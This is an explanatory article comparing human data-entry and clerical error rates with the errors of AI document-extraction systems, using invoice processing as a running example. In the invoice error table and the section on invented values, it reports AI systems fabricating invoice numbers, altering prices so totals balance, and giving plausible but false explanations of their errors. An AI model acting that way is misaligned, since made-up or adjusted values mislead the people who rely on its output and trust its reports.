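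Data extraction can be more reliable when the documents are well structured. In *Text data extraction for a prospective, research-focused data mart*, staff used double entry to collect 1,100 values from the reports of 100 lung function tests and made six errors, a rate of 0.5%. Five were typing mistakes, and the sixth was a male patient coded as female. The person who extracted the data knew this type of report well and had the patients' case histories available.

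At the other extreme, *Evaluating Data Abstraction Assistant, a novel software application for data abstraction* cites a study in which people extracting data from journal articles had an error rate of about 30%, regardless of experience. That study counted even small discrepancies from the answers it treated as correct as errors, so a less strict definition would have given a lower rate. The team developing the software, however, found in its own pilot work that less experienced people made more errors.

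The review by Garza and colleagues itself required abstraction, because a specialist in data quality had to find the number of errors and the number of fields in each paper. At least a year later, the same person repeated the work for a tenth of the papers. Agreement with the original figures was 97% for the number of fields but only 85% for the number of errors. Clerks may also have trouble reading documents such as suppliers' letters consistently.

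Clerks also sort things into categories, such as deciding which account an expense belongs to. Researchers do a similar task when they screen abstracts to decide which papers to include in a systematic review. *Error rates of human reviewers during abstract screening in systematic reviews* reports an error rate of 10.76% (confidence interval 7.43% to 14.09%). Screening requires scientific judgement, so a clerk who codes the same electricity bill every month should do much better. An error rate of several percent would not be surprising for unfamiliar expenses that fit two categories.

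A clerk can also copy a document perfectly and still put a wrong value into the system if the document is wrong. Hong, Yao and Pedersen (2013) examined this in a database of pathology results. According to a summary by the outsourcing firm Stealth Agents, 2.8% of the manually entered fields were wrong, while errors in the source documents affected between 0.1% and 0.9% in the cases where the researchers could check. If a supplier bills for 12 boxes after delivering 10, a clerk who types 12 has made no entry error, although the firm may overpay. An office that counts this against the clerk should count it against the AI system too.

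### Look-ups and calculations

Radiotherapy staff sometimes calculate a dose by hand using values from printed tables. In *FMEA occurrence values for four failure modes occurring using look-up tables* (2020), Nelson, Paxton and colleagues reviewed five years of such work at their own clinic. They repeated 109 calculations for whole-body irradiation, some done by the staff who plan doses and others by the physicists who check them. In 6.3% of the calculations, someone had taken the wrong value from a table, an error usually recognizable because the value came from the next row or column. Another 10.4% contained what looked like a typing error, and 4.2% had a skipped or miscopied step.

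These percentages are for whole calculations, each of which can involve several look-ups. If a calculation needed ten look-ups, an error rate of about 0.65% per look-up would produce a wrong value in 6.3% of calculations. The percentages may also be lower than the error rates for people's first attempts, because staff corrected the serious errors that the second check revealed, and the wrong versions did not stay in the permanent record.

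In 53.1% of the calculations, someone had rounded a number or used the nearest value in the table instead of working out the value in between. Nelson and colleagues thought this was often a deliberate way to save time. Every discrepancy changed the machine setting by less than 1.7%, so the error rate is above 50% if any departure from the exact procedure counts as an error, but zero if only harmful results count.

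Raymond Panko, who studies spreadsheets at the University of Hawaii, has compiled the broadest collection of error rates for mental work. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) gives a usual error rate of 1% to 5% for "simple but nontrivial" actions such as calculating or writing a line of computer code. In 14 laboratory studies, 967 people working alone on spreadsheets made errors in an average of 3.9% of cells.

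These rates apply to work that requires some thought. *Thinking is Bad* (Panko, 2008) gives a lower error rate of 0.2% to 0.5% for typing and other mechanical actions, which agrees well with the pooled 0.29% for single entry. For formulas, the error rate is 2% to 5%. A vendor who applied the 1% to 5% range to copying invoice numbers would be using a rate for harder work.

The same paper also contains a figure for whole spreadsheets. If people get 2% to 5% of formulas wrong, a spreadsheet with ten separate formulas has an 18% to 40% chance of containing at least one error. This range is even easier to misuse, because quoting it as the error rate for data entry would overstate Panko's own figure for typing errors by a factor of at least 36.

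Most of the spreadsheet experiments used students, and *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors* questions whether laboratory results apply to the workplace. It says nobody has watched developers in the field closely enough to see them make errors. Audits of spreadsheets used by companies do provide some workplace evidence. *Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2000) lists three large spreadsheets that auditors examined thoroughly, with errors in about 1.2%, 2.2% and 2.5% of cells. Another audit, of seven spreadsheets, found errors in only 0.4% of formula cells, but its method probably missed more than half of them. The results are consistent with the experiments, although three spreadsheets are a small sample for estimating a general rate.

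Practice may reduce errors less than people expect. When Panko and a colleague gave students a simple spreadsheet task, undergraduates made errors in 2.2% of cells, business students with little experience in 2.1%, and business students with at least 250 hours of experience in 1.1%. The differences were not statistically significant, but the experienced group had only 17 people, so even a real halving of the error rate could easily have failed to reach significance. Panko wrote in a later paper that novices commonly make about twice as many errors as experienced people.

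Some of the highest error rates include mistakes that people had not yet had a chance to fix. In two of the experiments on Panko's list, researchers recorded formula errors before participants could correct them, and got rates of 21% and 9.3%. Like the THERP values, these rates are not comparable with an AI system's finished output.

### The "about 1%" figure

Companies that sell automation often need a single number for human error. DigiParser, which sells software for extracting data from documents, tells buyers to apply "a conservative 1-2% manual error rate" to the number of fields they type. It then tells them to multiply the number of wrong fields by $50 to $150, the cost it gives for a serious error.

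For the invoice desk, this method gives 100 to 200 wrong fields a week, costing $5,000 to $30,000. The pooled rate for single entry gives 29 wrong fields, costing $1,450 to $4,350. Even the lower estimate assumes that every wrong field is a serious error. The advice is conservative only if the clerks are worse than average typists or the invoices are hard to read.

The 1% figure has no clear origin in a single study, though several published numbers that describe different things are close to it. It is near the 0.92% error rate for students typing once, and it is the bottom of Panko's range for tasks that require thought. Some clinical data managers also use it as a limit. *Measuring Data Quality* (2023) says that organizations commonly accept up to 50 errors per 10,000 fields overall, with limits of 20 to 100 per 10,000 (0.2% to 1%) for less important fields. These limits are the most errors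 an organization will tolerate, and its staff may make far fewer.

*Measuring Data Quality* also warns that the counting method alone can change an error rate by a factor of two or more. Suppose two firms find the same ten errors in a database where half of the fields are filled in automatically. If only one firm includes those fields in its total, its error rate will be half the other's. A 1% error rate reported without its counting rules could therefore be 0.5% or 2% under another firm's rules.

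An error rate of 1% is a reasonable rough guess for a beginner typing from a form when no one enters the data a second time as a check. It is too high for trained staff copying from clear forms, and far too low for people who have to find and interpret information in messy records.

### Ranges for different operations

The clerk at the invoice desk gets 1% of fields wrong, which is closer to the students' error rate than to the certified staff's. If the job is only to copy clear invoices, a well-trained replacement might make between 4 and 41 errors a week, fewer than the AI system's 60. If the clerk has to work out account numbers from emails and old correspondence, even a good replacement might make hundreds. The office therefore needs to know how much time the clerk spends on each kind of work before it can choose a human error rate from the studies.

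| Operation | Typical human error rate | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Typing from a form, once | 0.04% to 0.4% of fields | Research projects with clear forms, before correction by a second person |
| Typing from a form, once | 0.5% to 2% of fields | Students, volunteers and the less accurate survey sites |
| Typing twice and resolving mismatches | 0.005% to 0.3% of fields | Errors left after correction; mistakes made both times may remain |
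| Finding data in medical records | 0.7% to 28% of fields, 6.6% on average | Lowest when records are well structured |
| Looking up values in tables | About 4% to 9% of calculations | Trained radiotherapy staff; several look-ups may go into each calculation |
| Calculating or writing a spreadsheet formula | 1% to 5% of actions | Mostly people working alone, without a formal check |
| Sorting abstracts by whether they meet set criteria | 7% to 14% of decisions | Research reviewers; routine office coding may be easier |

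## Which classifications of human error fit AI systems

An overall error rate doesn't distinguish a skipped field from a mistyped one, although the two have different causes and remedies. HRA therefore classifies errors, mainly either by what went wrong in the work or by what went wrong in the worker's mind. The first classification fits AI systems almost unchanged, but most of the second does not.

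Swain and Guttmann classified errors by their outward form. An error of omission is leaving out a task or a step, and an error of commission is doing a step wrongly, for example by acting on the wrong object. They listed adding an act that the task does not call for, doing steps out of order, and acting too early or too late as separate kinds of commission because their causes often differ. An extra act counts as an error only if it could harm the system.

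James Reason (2008), in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, classified errors by intention. Slips and lapses happen when a person has the right plan but fails to carry it out, either by doing something unintended (a slip) or by forgetting something (a lapse). A mistake happens when the person follows a wrong plan. Mistakes are rule-based when the person misapplies a familiar rule or uses a bad one, and knowledge-based when the person faces something new without a rule. For example, a physician who means to write 0.5 milligrams but writes 5 makes a slip, while a junior doctor who does not know that kidney patients need a different dose makes a knowledge-based mistake. A violation happens when someone deliberately breaks a rule, such as by approving an invoice without opening it.

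### Ten invoice errors

The table lists ten errors that could happen at the invoice desk. Most could have more than one origin, so the table gives a likely one for each.

| Error | Outward form | Likely origin for a clerk | Possible source in an AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| The due date is missing, though the invoice shows it | Omission | Lapse: the phone rang | Misses the date in a crowded layout |
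| The last 30 lines of a long invoice are missing | Omission | Lapse: the clerk lost the place after a break | Output stops early |
| Tax of 2.32 becomes 4.32 | Commission | Slip | Misreads a digit |
| The net total is in the field for the gross total | Commission (wrong object) | Slip | Reads the number correctly but assigns it to the wrong field |
| 2 March, written 02/03, becomes February 3 | Commission | Rule-based mistake: the clerk uses the American date order | Applies the wrong date order |
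| Canadian dollars become US dollars | Commission | Knowledge-based mistake: a new clerk does not know that Canada also uses "$" | Defaults to the more common currency |
| An invoice number appears, though the invoice has none | Extra act | Violation: the software rejects a blank | Produces a plausible number |
| A line price changes so that the lines add up to the total | Commission | Violation: the clerk wants the invoice to balance | Alters the price to fit the total |
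| One line appears twice | Extra act | Lapse | Repeats a row |
| A payment goes out before anyone matches the invoice to the order | Wrong order | Lapse or violation | An agent runs its steps in the wrong order |

Researchers have reported most of these errors in AI systems. *UNIKIE-BENCH* (2026), a test of models that read documents, reports the misread tax and the net total entered in the gross field. Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Recognition to Reasoning*, found missing values, swapped dates, wrong currencies, invented invoice numbers and altered prices when they tested models on receipts and travel documents. Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026), in *ExtractBench*, name stopping early and duplicating rows among the typical failures on long lists.

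Classifying errors by their outward form transfers well to AI systems because a scorer needs only the document and the output, plus a log of the steps to judge their order. The scorer doesn't need to know whether a clerk or an AI system did the work.

The origin of an error is harder to establish. A clerk who typed 4.32 can usually tell a colleague whether it was a slip of the finger or a misunderstanding, though people cannot always explain their errors. Read, Shorrock and colleagues (2021), in *State of science*, recount that pilots in early research on cockpit errors were often as perplexed by their errors as the psychologists were. The output of a language model, the kind of AI behind most of these systems, contains no evidence of an intention carried out wrongly or a lapse of attention. Asking the model to explain an error is little help because, as Schneier and Sanders (2025) point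 out in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, models can give plausible-sounding but ridiculous explanations.

THERP also assumes that people intend to do the job properly. HRA does not count sabotage as error, so Swain and Guttmann's probabilities describe people with this intention, including those who depart from a procedure because they believe another way is better. An analyst can usually assume this of a clerk, but it is hard to test for a model. Even if the assumption held, the probabilities would not apply to the model, because they come from measurements and judgements of people.

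Repeating the task can replace some of the missing information. If a clerk enters a date wrongly but gets it right when given the same invoice a month later, the first error was probably a slip, whereas a repeated error was probably a mistake. An office can also run an invoice through an AI system several times. *Not as Sweet by Another Name* (2026) tried taking the majority answer from three runs. This can remove random errors, but the paper warns that repetition only reproduces errors caused by the file format. If the system's settings make every run identical, the office has to vary the prompt (the written instructions) or the file slightly between runs.

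Developers often classify AI errors by where they arise in the processing. *OCR or Not?* (2026) traces them to misread characters, misinterpreted layout, a poorly matched prompt, the model's limits, or inconsistencies in the list of fields. This is more useful than asking whether the model had a lapse, because knowing the source helps developers choose a repair. But the study derives its categories from a language model's explanations of the errors, and those explanations may be wrong.

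### Which performance shaping factors apply

Fatigue, boredom and the time of day affect clerks but not models, though a model can still do worse as a job goes on. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tested 19 models on long editing jobs in 52 professional fields. Even the best models corrupted an average of 25% of a document's content after 20 interactions. This is equivalent to spoiling about 1.4% of the remaining correct content in each interaction, although the actual errors were sparse and severe. A system that starts afresh with each invoice should avoid this problem, but an agent that updates the same spreadsheet all week may not.

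Unclear instructions affect both clerks and AI systems. *Information Extraction from Electricity Invoices with General-Purpose Large Language Models* (Gómez and Sánchez, 2026) tested prompts on 2,400 synthetic Spanish invoices, using the F1 score, which falls when a system misses values or supplies wrong ones. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 78.4% with instructions alone, 90.1% with one worked example and 97.6% with three. The shortfall from a perfect score shrank by a factor of nine, although the three tests did not cover exactly the same layouts. Changing the settings that control randomness moved the score by less than 0.6 points. The model is old, so the effect of adding examples may be smaller in current systems.

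More examples do not always help, however. *From Pixels to Pairs* (2026) tested small open models, and one of them recognized the most fields on a set of forms when it had no examples.

Poor document quality is also a problem for both people and AI systems. *From Pixels to Pairs* gave its models text from 47 forms, either clean or produced by optical character recognition (OCR), software that turns an image of a page into text. The model that did best on clean text reproduced 50% of the fields exactly. Its score fell to 25% with the most accurate OCR program and 6% with the least helpful one. The models received only text, so a system that works from the page image might lose less accuracy.

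An office needs values measured on AI to account for document length. Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues tested 14 systems on 370 business documents. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 87.9% on documents of up to ten pages and 27.9% on those of more than fifty. LlamaExtract, a product of the company that ran the test, fell only from 96.6% to 94.4%. But the number of pages may not be the cause. In a separate benchmark from the company Contextual AI, also called *ExtractBench* (2026), the pass rate was highest on the longest documents, credit agreements of 100 to 250 pages. No leading model produced valid output for financial filings with 369 fields. The main problem was how much the system had to write, which should matter little for a ten-field invoice.

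Newer systems can handle much larger outputs. *ExtractBench Pro* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 deliberately difficult documents, some of which require extracting thousands of values. The best system made no errors on 61 of the documents. Some of the remaining failures came from not applying a definition given in the document. A clerk who used the usual meaning of "net" on an invoice that defined it differently would make a rule-based mistake.

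The model version can matter more than any difference between two trained clerks. Wang and colleagues tested three sizes of one model, InternVL3, which scored 38%, 58% and 64%. They also gave several models two stages of extra training. The second stage raised one model's score from 77% to 80% but lowered the smallest InternVL3's from 65% to 45%. An update can therefore make a system worse, and it affects every invoice processed afterwards, whereas an office rarely replaces all its clerks at once.

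Unfamiliar layouts are less of a problem than they used to be. Gómez and Sánchez cite an older machine-learning system whose precision, the share of its answers that were right, fell from 92% on familiar layouts to 67% on an unfamiliar one. Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 95% on layouts unlike its examples. But changes that a clerk would barely notice can still matter, including a change of file format, for which HEART has no multiplier. In *Not as Sweet by Another Name*, one system was right 69.9% of the time on a task when the input was a CSV file, a plain table with values separated by commas, and 98.7% of the time when the same content was in Markdown, a simple text format.

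These measurements cannot simply be put into HEART's formula, because they come from different models, documents and scores, and they do not show that the effects multiply when two bad conditions occur together. An office with poor scans and a vague prompt has to test the two together.

### Invented values

Inventing a value with no basis in the document seems to be the error most peculiar to AI. Wang and colleagues compared Google's Gemini-3-Pro with a small model they had trained on receipts. Gemini invented 516 values and the small model 248, but the small model also missed 849 values and misread 727. Gemini often supplied a plausible invoice number when the receipt had none. It also guessed that a purchase took place in London because the price was in pounds. In *From Pixels to Pairs*, OCR software turned the date 7/6/2016 into "7/0z018", which a model then changed to 7/02/2018.

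How often a model guesses depends partly on its training. In the second stage of training, Wang and colleagues gave their model up to 1 point for a correct value, 0.3 for correctly leaving a field blank, and nothing for missing a value. It lost 0.5 for filling in a field that should have been blank. Suppose the model always finds the right value if there is one, and b is the chance that there is none. Filling in the field then earns an average of (1 − b) − 0.5b points, and leaving it blank earns 0.3b. Leaving it blank scores better only when b is above 1 ÷ 1.8, or about 0.56, which means the value is more likely to be absent than present. Without the reward for blanks and the penalty for false entries, filling in the field would never score worse. The training reduced false entries by up to 69% in complex fields.

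People invent values too, sometimes for similar reasons. A clerk whose software requires an invoice number may type "0001" or repeat the order number. Swain and Guttmann describe operators who loosen the tolerances on equipment because managers have punished them for unnecessary shutdowns. A clerk who gets into trouble when an invoice does not balance has a similar incentive to change a price.

Honest people also fill gaps with whatever is familiar. James Reason thought that when the mind lacks the information it needs, it falls back on a response that is frequent and suits the context. Train drivers occasionally see a red signal as green because it has been green whenever they have passed it before. After a series of questions whose answers are "oak", "croak", "joke", "cloak" and "smoke", most people who are asked what the white of an egg is called answer "yolk".

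These examples show that people make such errors, but not how often clerks make them. The main studies of data entry count wrong fields without separating out those with invented values, so a vendor cannot use them to show that a system invents fewer values than a clerk.

### Whether AI errors differ in kind

Schneier and Sanders argue that AI mistakes differ from human ones more in their weirdness than in how often they happen or how much harm they do. Human errors cluster at the edges of a person's knowledge, get worse with fatigue, and often come with an admission of ignorance. They write that a language model makes errors at seemingly random points and sounds just as confident when it is wrong. It might be as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to propose that cabbages eat goats. If this account is right, checks designed around human weaknesses will miss many AI errors.

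They acknowledge some overlap between AI and human errors. Small changes in wording can alter a model's answers, as they can people's answers in opinion polls. Models also favor familiar names, and some lose track of facts in the middle of a long document. Human errors are not always sensible either. Reason quotes a 1711 account of a man who meant to keep an odd pebble, but threw his watch into the Thames and put the pebble in his pocket.

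In one test of document extraction, AI errors were concentrated in certain fields rather than spread evenly. Gómez and Sánchez tested Gemini 1.5 Pro on layouts unlike the examples it was given, and its precision was at least 99% for 62% of field types and below 50% for 4%. The website and customer service phone number were among the fields with persistent problems. An office could identify such fields by testing and check them more often, as it would for a clerk who struggles with foreign addresses.

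The argument is stronger for causes. An experienced supervisor can guess that a new clerk will make more errors at month-end, but would be unlikely to guess that saving a table in a different format could raise a model's error rate from about 1% to 30%. The mix of errors can also differ. In *Who Fails Where?* (2026), a study of ultrasound reports, the human mostly broke data-entry rules, while the model mostly left things out or used inconsistent terms. An office can therefore use the same categories for clerks and models, but the two may make each kind of error at different rates and need different checks.

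### The objection to counting errors

Some human factors researchers object to the word "error". Read and colleagues argue that it directs attention to the last person who touched the system and away from the design, the rules and the management. They cite Alphonse Chapanis, a psychologist who studied crash landings of the B-17 bomber in the Second World War. Pilots were retracting the landing gear by mistake because the switches for the flaps and the landing gear were identical and side by side. Chapanis put a small rubber wheel on one control and a wedge on the other, and such errors virtually disappeared.

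Read and colleagues also report the criticism that counting errors encourages people to see workers as unreliable parts that automation should replace. This criticism applies directly to AI sales material. If a badly labelled screen causes half of a clerk's wrong dates, a fair comparison requires fixing the label before anyone buys software. The AI system might get the same field wrong for the same reason.

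Counting errors is often how people discover a bad design. Reason describes British studies of trains that passed signals at danger, which found that a few signals accounted for a very large proportion of the cases. This pointed to the placing and visibility of those signals rather than to careless drivers. Analysts had to decide what counted as passing a signal before they could see this pattern. Read and colleagues themselves support using error-identification methods to predict design problems, as long as analysts also consider the wider system.

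Swain and Guttmann tried to answer the objection by separating errors caused mainly by the situation from those caused mainly by the person, and they thought most errors in well-organized work came mainly from the situation. Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues made a similar distinction when they prepared the answer key for their AI test. When several systems disagreed about a field, the researchers rewrote its description if more than one reading was defensible, and treated the disagreement as a model failure only if a single reading was. An office could apply the same rule when its clerks disagree.

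### Proposals to extend HRA

Most proposals to bring AI into HRA still concern the reliability of people. *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence* (Skogstad, Boring and Hayes, 2024) considers how to analyze someone who works with an AI system. The simplest way is to use existing factors. SPAR-H's ergonomics factor already covers software, and an analyst could also treat the AI system as adding complexity or requiring more training. But nobody set those factors' multipliers with AI in mind, so Skogstad and colleagues would prefer new task types and factors.

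They also warn that a system that keeps learning soon makes the analysis out of date, and that people who rarely have to step in may lose their skills or fail to notice when they are needed. An analyst could easily be too optimistic about how well these people will perform. If no human takes part in the decision, there is no human action to analyze. Their proposals could therefore help estimate how reliably a clerk reviews the AI system's invoices, but not how often the system itself gets a field wrong.

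Other researchers use AI as a tool for HRA. Xiao and colleagues suggest that AI could update human error probabilities as workload and conditions change. *TEAM-SimHRA* (Xiao and Tong, 2026) uses several language models to simulate a human team. Such a simulation would need checking against real people, because a model can make the same kinds of error as a person under quite different conditions.

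### A scheme for clerks and AI systems

An office can compare human and AI errors by recording each error's form, where it started, whether it recurs, and the conditions under which it occurred. The office doesn't need a theory of how the clerk reasoned or how the model produced its output.

| What to record | Categories | How to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Missing value; wrong value; value in the wrong field; value with no basis in the document; duplicate; step out of order | Compare the output with the document and the log |
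| Source | Document; instructions; the clerk or AI system | Ask a second reader whether the page is legible and whether the instructions allow more than one answer |
| Recurrence | One-off; repeatable | Give the clerk the same invoice some weeks later; run it through the AI system again |
| Conditions | For both: type and quality of document, number of values, wording of instructions. For a clerk: experience, speed, time of day. For AI: model version, file format, settings | Write them down before the test |

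Suppose the invoice desk sorts its errors by form, again with invented numbers.

| Form of error | Clerk | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | 55 | 15 |
| Value in the wrong field | 25 | 10 |
| Missing value | 15 | 15 |
| Value with no basis in the document | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 60 |

If 400 of the week's 10,000 fields should be blank, those 400 are the only opportunities to invent a value. The clerk's probability of inventing a value is then 5 ÷ 400, or 1.25%, and the AI system's is 20 ÷ 400, or 5%. The AI system makes 40% fewer errors overall but is four times as likely to invent a value. Before buying the system, the office might require it to show where on the invoice it found each value.

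## Putting human and AI errors on the same count

To compare the clerk's 100 errors with the AI system's 60, the office has to sort both sets into the same categories and count them at the same stage of checking. The clerk and the system also need the same documents, instructions, tools and time. The office must also decide whether to count wrong fields or wrong invoices, and how much worse a misdirected payment is than a misspelled street.

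### Fields and invoices

The field error rate is the share of fields that are wrong, and the document error rate is the share of documents with at least one wrong field. If every field has the same chance e of being wrong and errors are independent, all n fields of a document are right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. Therefore:

document error rate = 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

For ten-field invoices, the clerk's error rate of 1% per field means that 9.6% of invoices contain at least one error, and the AI system's 0.6% per field means that 5.8% do. A vendor who compared the AI system's 0.6% of fields with the clerk's 9.6% of invoices would make the clerk look 16 times as error-prone as the AI system, when the real ratio is 1.7.

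Errors are often not independent, since one bad scan can cause errors across a whole page. If the AI system's 60 errors are in all ten fields of six invoices, only 0.6% of invoices contain errors.

| How the errors fall | Clerk (100 wrong fields) | AI system (60 wrong fields) |
|---|---|---|
| One per invoice | 10% of invoices wrong | 6% |
| Independently | 9.6% | 5.8% |
| Ten per invoice | 1% | 0.6% |

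The clerk could even have the lower document error rate. If the clerk's errors were all in ten unreadable invoices and the AI system's were each in a different invoice, the clerk would spoil 10 invoices and the AI system 60. The document error rate should matter most to an office that sends back the whole invoice for any error, while the field error rate should matter more to one that corrects single fields. An office can't work out either rate from the other without knowing how the errors cluster, so it should count both.

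In *Beyond Accuracy*, Patel, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested AI systems on 750 synthetic bank checks, each with a payee, amount, date and bank. The ranking of two OpenAI models depended on whether they were scored by field or by whole check. GPT-5 had a higher F1 score for fields than the older GPT-4.1 (0.928 against 0.909), but GPT-4.1 got all four fields right on more of the checks (45.4% against 41.7%).

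Subtracting an F1 score from 1 also doesn't give a field error rate. GPT-4.1 found nearly every date on the checks, but only about 65% of the dates it returned were right, because it also picked up other text that looked like a date. F1 combines these two shares into 0.79, which could be misread as meaning that 21% of the returned dates were wrong, when the actual figure was about 35%.

### Instructions, tools and time

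The conditions under which people take a test can determine whether an AI model outscores them. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 153 people answer questions about images from ten tests designed for AI models. Participants got 66.9% right when they saw an image for 80 milliseconds and then read the question, and 81.0% right when they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. Of 20 AI models, 13 beat the first score and only 6 beat the second.

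A clerk who normally enlarges a blurred total should be able to do so in the test, but an office might well test clerks on a screen where they can't zoom in. On one set of questions about small details in large images, Kang and colleagues measured human accuracy at 60.6% under the best conditions, although the published human score was almost 99%. The two tests differed in their questions and answer options, but some details may also have been too small to see on a fixed-size screen.

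Published human scores seldom come with enough detail to check for such problems. Of the 101 reports on image tests that Kang and colleagues audited, 52 gave no human score, and another 28 gave one without the number of participants. Only one stated a time limit. A vendor who calls a system "better than human" based on such a test may have no way of knowing what the humans were allowed to do.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a proposal for comparing AI with human abilities, recommends giving people the same instructions, worked examples, response format and tools as the AI system. For example, if the prompt explains which of three dates to enter, an office clerk needs the same rule in writing. Otherwise the test partly measures the difference in instructions. *Core open science practices in major medical journals* reports that reviewers audited labels recording whether papers shared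 their data, and corrected about a third of them. Many corrections came from disagreement over what counted as sharing rather than from carelessness.

The rules also have to cover blanks. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (Zhang, 2026) reports that in a test of questions about long documents, the official answer to 14 "how many" questions about absent things was 0. The official answer to another 56 "how many" questions, some of almost identical form, was "Not answerable". A system that consistently followed either convention would lose marks. An invoice without a tax amount poses the same problem, so the office should decide in advance whether to enter a zero or leave the field empty.

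Tools are harder to match, because the clerk may have a supplier list, an email archive and a colleague at the next desk. Taking them away tests reading ability, but the result is a poor guide to the clerk's normal work. An office choosing between a clerk and an AI system should give each the tools it would have in daily use, and note the differences. If the AI system fails only because it lacks access to the supplier list, connecting it to the list may be cheaper than rejecting it.

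The clerk should also work at a normal pace. If the office compares the errors left after checking, it should include the staff time each set of checks takes.

### Who the clerks should be

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That sample suits a comparison with people in general, but an office would be replacing or assisting people with accounts experience, which most adults lack. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, advise researchers to choose novices, experts or a mixture to suit the comparison they want to make. They also exclude members of the research team, and criticize a claim of better-than-human image classification that relied on a single human annotator.

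*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, recommends reporting the number of human participants, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them, and what resources they had. It also recommends reporting any differences between the human and AI tests. The following checklist applies these recommendations to the invoice desk.

| What to settle | For the invoice desk |
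|---|---|
| Who takes part | Clerks who do this work now, including temporary staff if they would otherwise do it; nobody from the project team |
| How the office picks them | By lot from the staff list, not by asking for volunteers or choosing the best |
| Experience | Months in the job, with beginners' results shown separately |
| The work | The same invoices as the AI system, in a different random order for each clerk |
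| Preparation | The same written rules and examples, and a short trial run to find unclear instructions |
| Conditions | Usual screen, tools, pace and breaks |
| Results | The average, the spread between clerks, and every known difference from the AI test |

The office can also use the spread to find improvements. If the AI system beats the average clerk but not the three best, the office may gain more from learning what those three do differently than from using the system.

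### Severity

An error rate also depends on how strictly the scorer treats small errors. *Assessing the Feasibility and Acceptability of a Bespoke Large Language Model Pipeline* describes a system that extracted 173 fields from public health studies. Only 42% were fully accurate, but reviewers judged 68% acceptable by the standard they would apply to a person. The system's error rate was 58% if small errors counted and 32% if they didn't. A vendor could truthfully quote the 32% beside a staff error rate that counted small errors.

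Error rates can also vary with a field's importance. *Implementation of good clinical practice in clinical research* describes a clinical trial in which 1.5% of entries were wrong for both critical and moderately important variables, and the rate was highest for minor ones. If a test of an AI system covers only amounts and account numbers, the right comparison is with the clerk's errors in those fields.

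An office can combine different kinds of error by giving each a weight. Take the previous section's invented breakdown of errors by form, and suppose a missing value counts 1, because a blank is easy to spot, a wrong or misplaced value counts 3, and an invented value counts 10. The totals are:

clerk: 15 × 1 + 80 × 3 + 5 × 10 = 305

AI system: 15 × 1 + 25 × 3 + 20 × 10 = 290

The AI system's advantage shrinks from 40% to 5%. If an invented value had a weight above 11, the clerk would do better. The weights are a matter of judgement, and such a small change in them can decide the result, so the office should set them before anyone sees the errors.

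### Errors in the reference standard

A scorer counts disagreements with a reference standard, and some of the reference answers may be wrong. Suppose each field has one right value. Let e be the worker's error rate, r the reference's error rate, B the chance that both are wrong on the same field, and S the chance that both give the same wrong value. The worker and the reference can disagree in three ways:

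- The worker is wrong and the reference is right, with probability e − B.
- The reference is wrong and the worker is right, with probability r − B.
- Both are wrong but give different values, with probability B − S.

Adding these gives:

disagreement = e + r − B − S

Suppose the AI system gets 0.6% of fields wrong, the reference gets 0.5% wrong, and their errors are independent. B is then 0.006 × 0.005, or 0.003%. If they never give the same wrong value, S is zero and the disagreement is 1.097%. Scored against this reference, the AI system appears to make about 110 errors a week instead of 60, and the clerk about 150 instead of 100. The reference's errors reduce the AI system's apparent advantage from 40% to 27%.

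If the office knows r, and the errors really are independent with no shared wrong values, it can recover the true rate:

e = (disagreement − r) ÷ (1 − r)

Medical statisticians use similar corrections for diagnostic tests. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* explains that these corrections require the reference's error rate to be known and its errors to be independent of the test's.

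Independence is doubtful when clerks made the reference. Suppose that 40 of the reference's 50 wrong fields are smudged digits that the clerk under test misreads in the same way, and that the clerk and the reference share no other errors. B and S are then both 0.4%, and the clerk's disagreement is 1 + 0.5 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.7%. The clerk appears to make 70 errors and the AI system still appears to make 110, so the clerk wrongly ranks ahead of the AI system. In simulations of medical tests, *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* found strong bias in the difference between two tests only when one test's errors were closely correlated with the reference's and the other's were not, as in this example. A reference made by a similar AI system could favor the AI system in the same way.

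Formatting can also favor the clerk. The original scoring in the test that Zhang revised marked 1,358,000 as wrong if the reference was 1358000. Clerks who follow the same house style as the people who made the reference will rarely lose marks this way. The office should convert dates, amounts and names to a common format before comparing them.

Reference answers made during ordinary work can be poor. Nachbar, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms*, checked the values that hospital staff had entered for ten patients and found that about 7.5% needed changing. In a larger group, they checked 24 cases where staff had left a date blank and the AI model had supplied one. The notes contained the date in 23 of these cases, but the model had found the right one in only 14. Scoring the model against the blanks would have counted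 all 24 dates as errors.

More careful procedures reduce errors in the reference answers but don't eliminate them. *Beyond human gold standards* describes a reference that two reviewers and an adjudicator made for 1,020 research abstracts. A later review put its accuracy at 96.3% on whether a trial tested a drug, which is far too low to tell a 1% error rate from 0.6%. Reference errors can also change which system looks best. After researchers corrected the answers in a test of writing database queries, 16 AI systems moved by up to nine places in the ranking, according to *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026).

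A much better reference is possible for clear printed material. To test *import_pentacam*, software that reads measurements from eye-scan printouts, its developers accepted values on which two AI readers agreed and had people review the rest. A check for values that contradicted one another found 2 errors among the 11,488 agreed values, or 0.017%. The software's error rate was about 1%. The check would miss a wrong value that was consistent with the others, but the reference's error rate would have to be many times higher than the check found to change the software's measured error rate much.

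### The American Medical Directory

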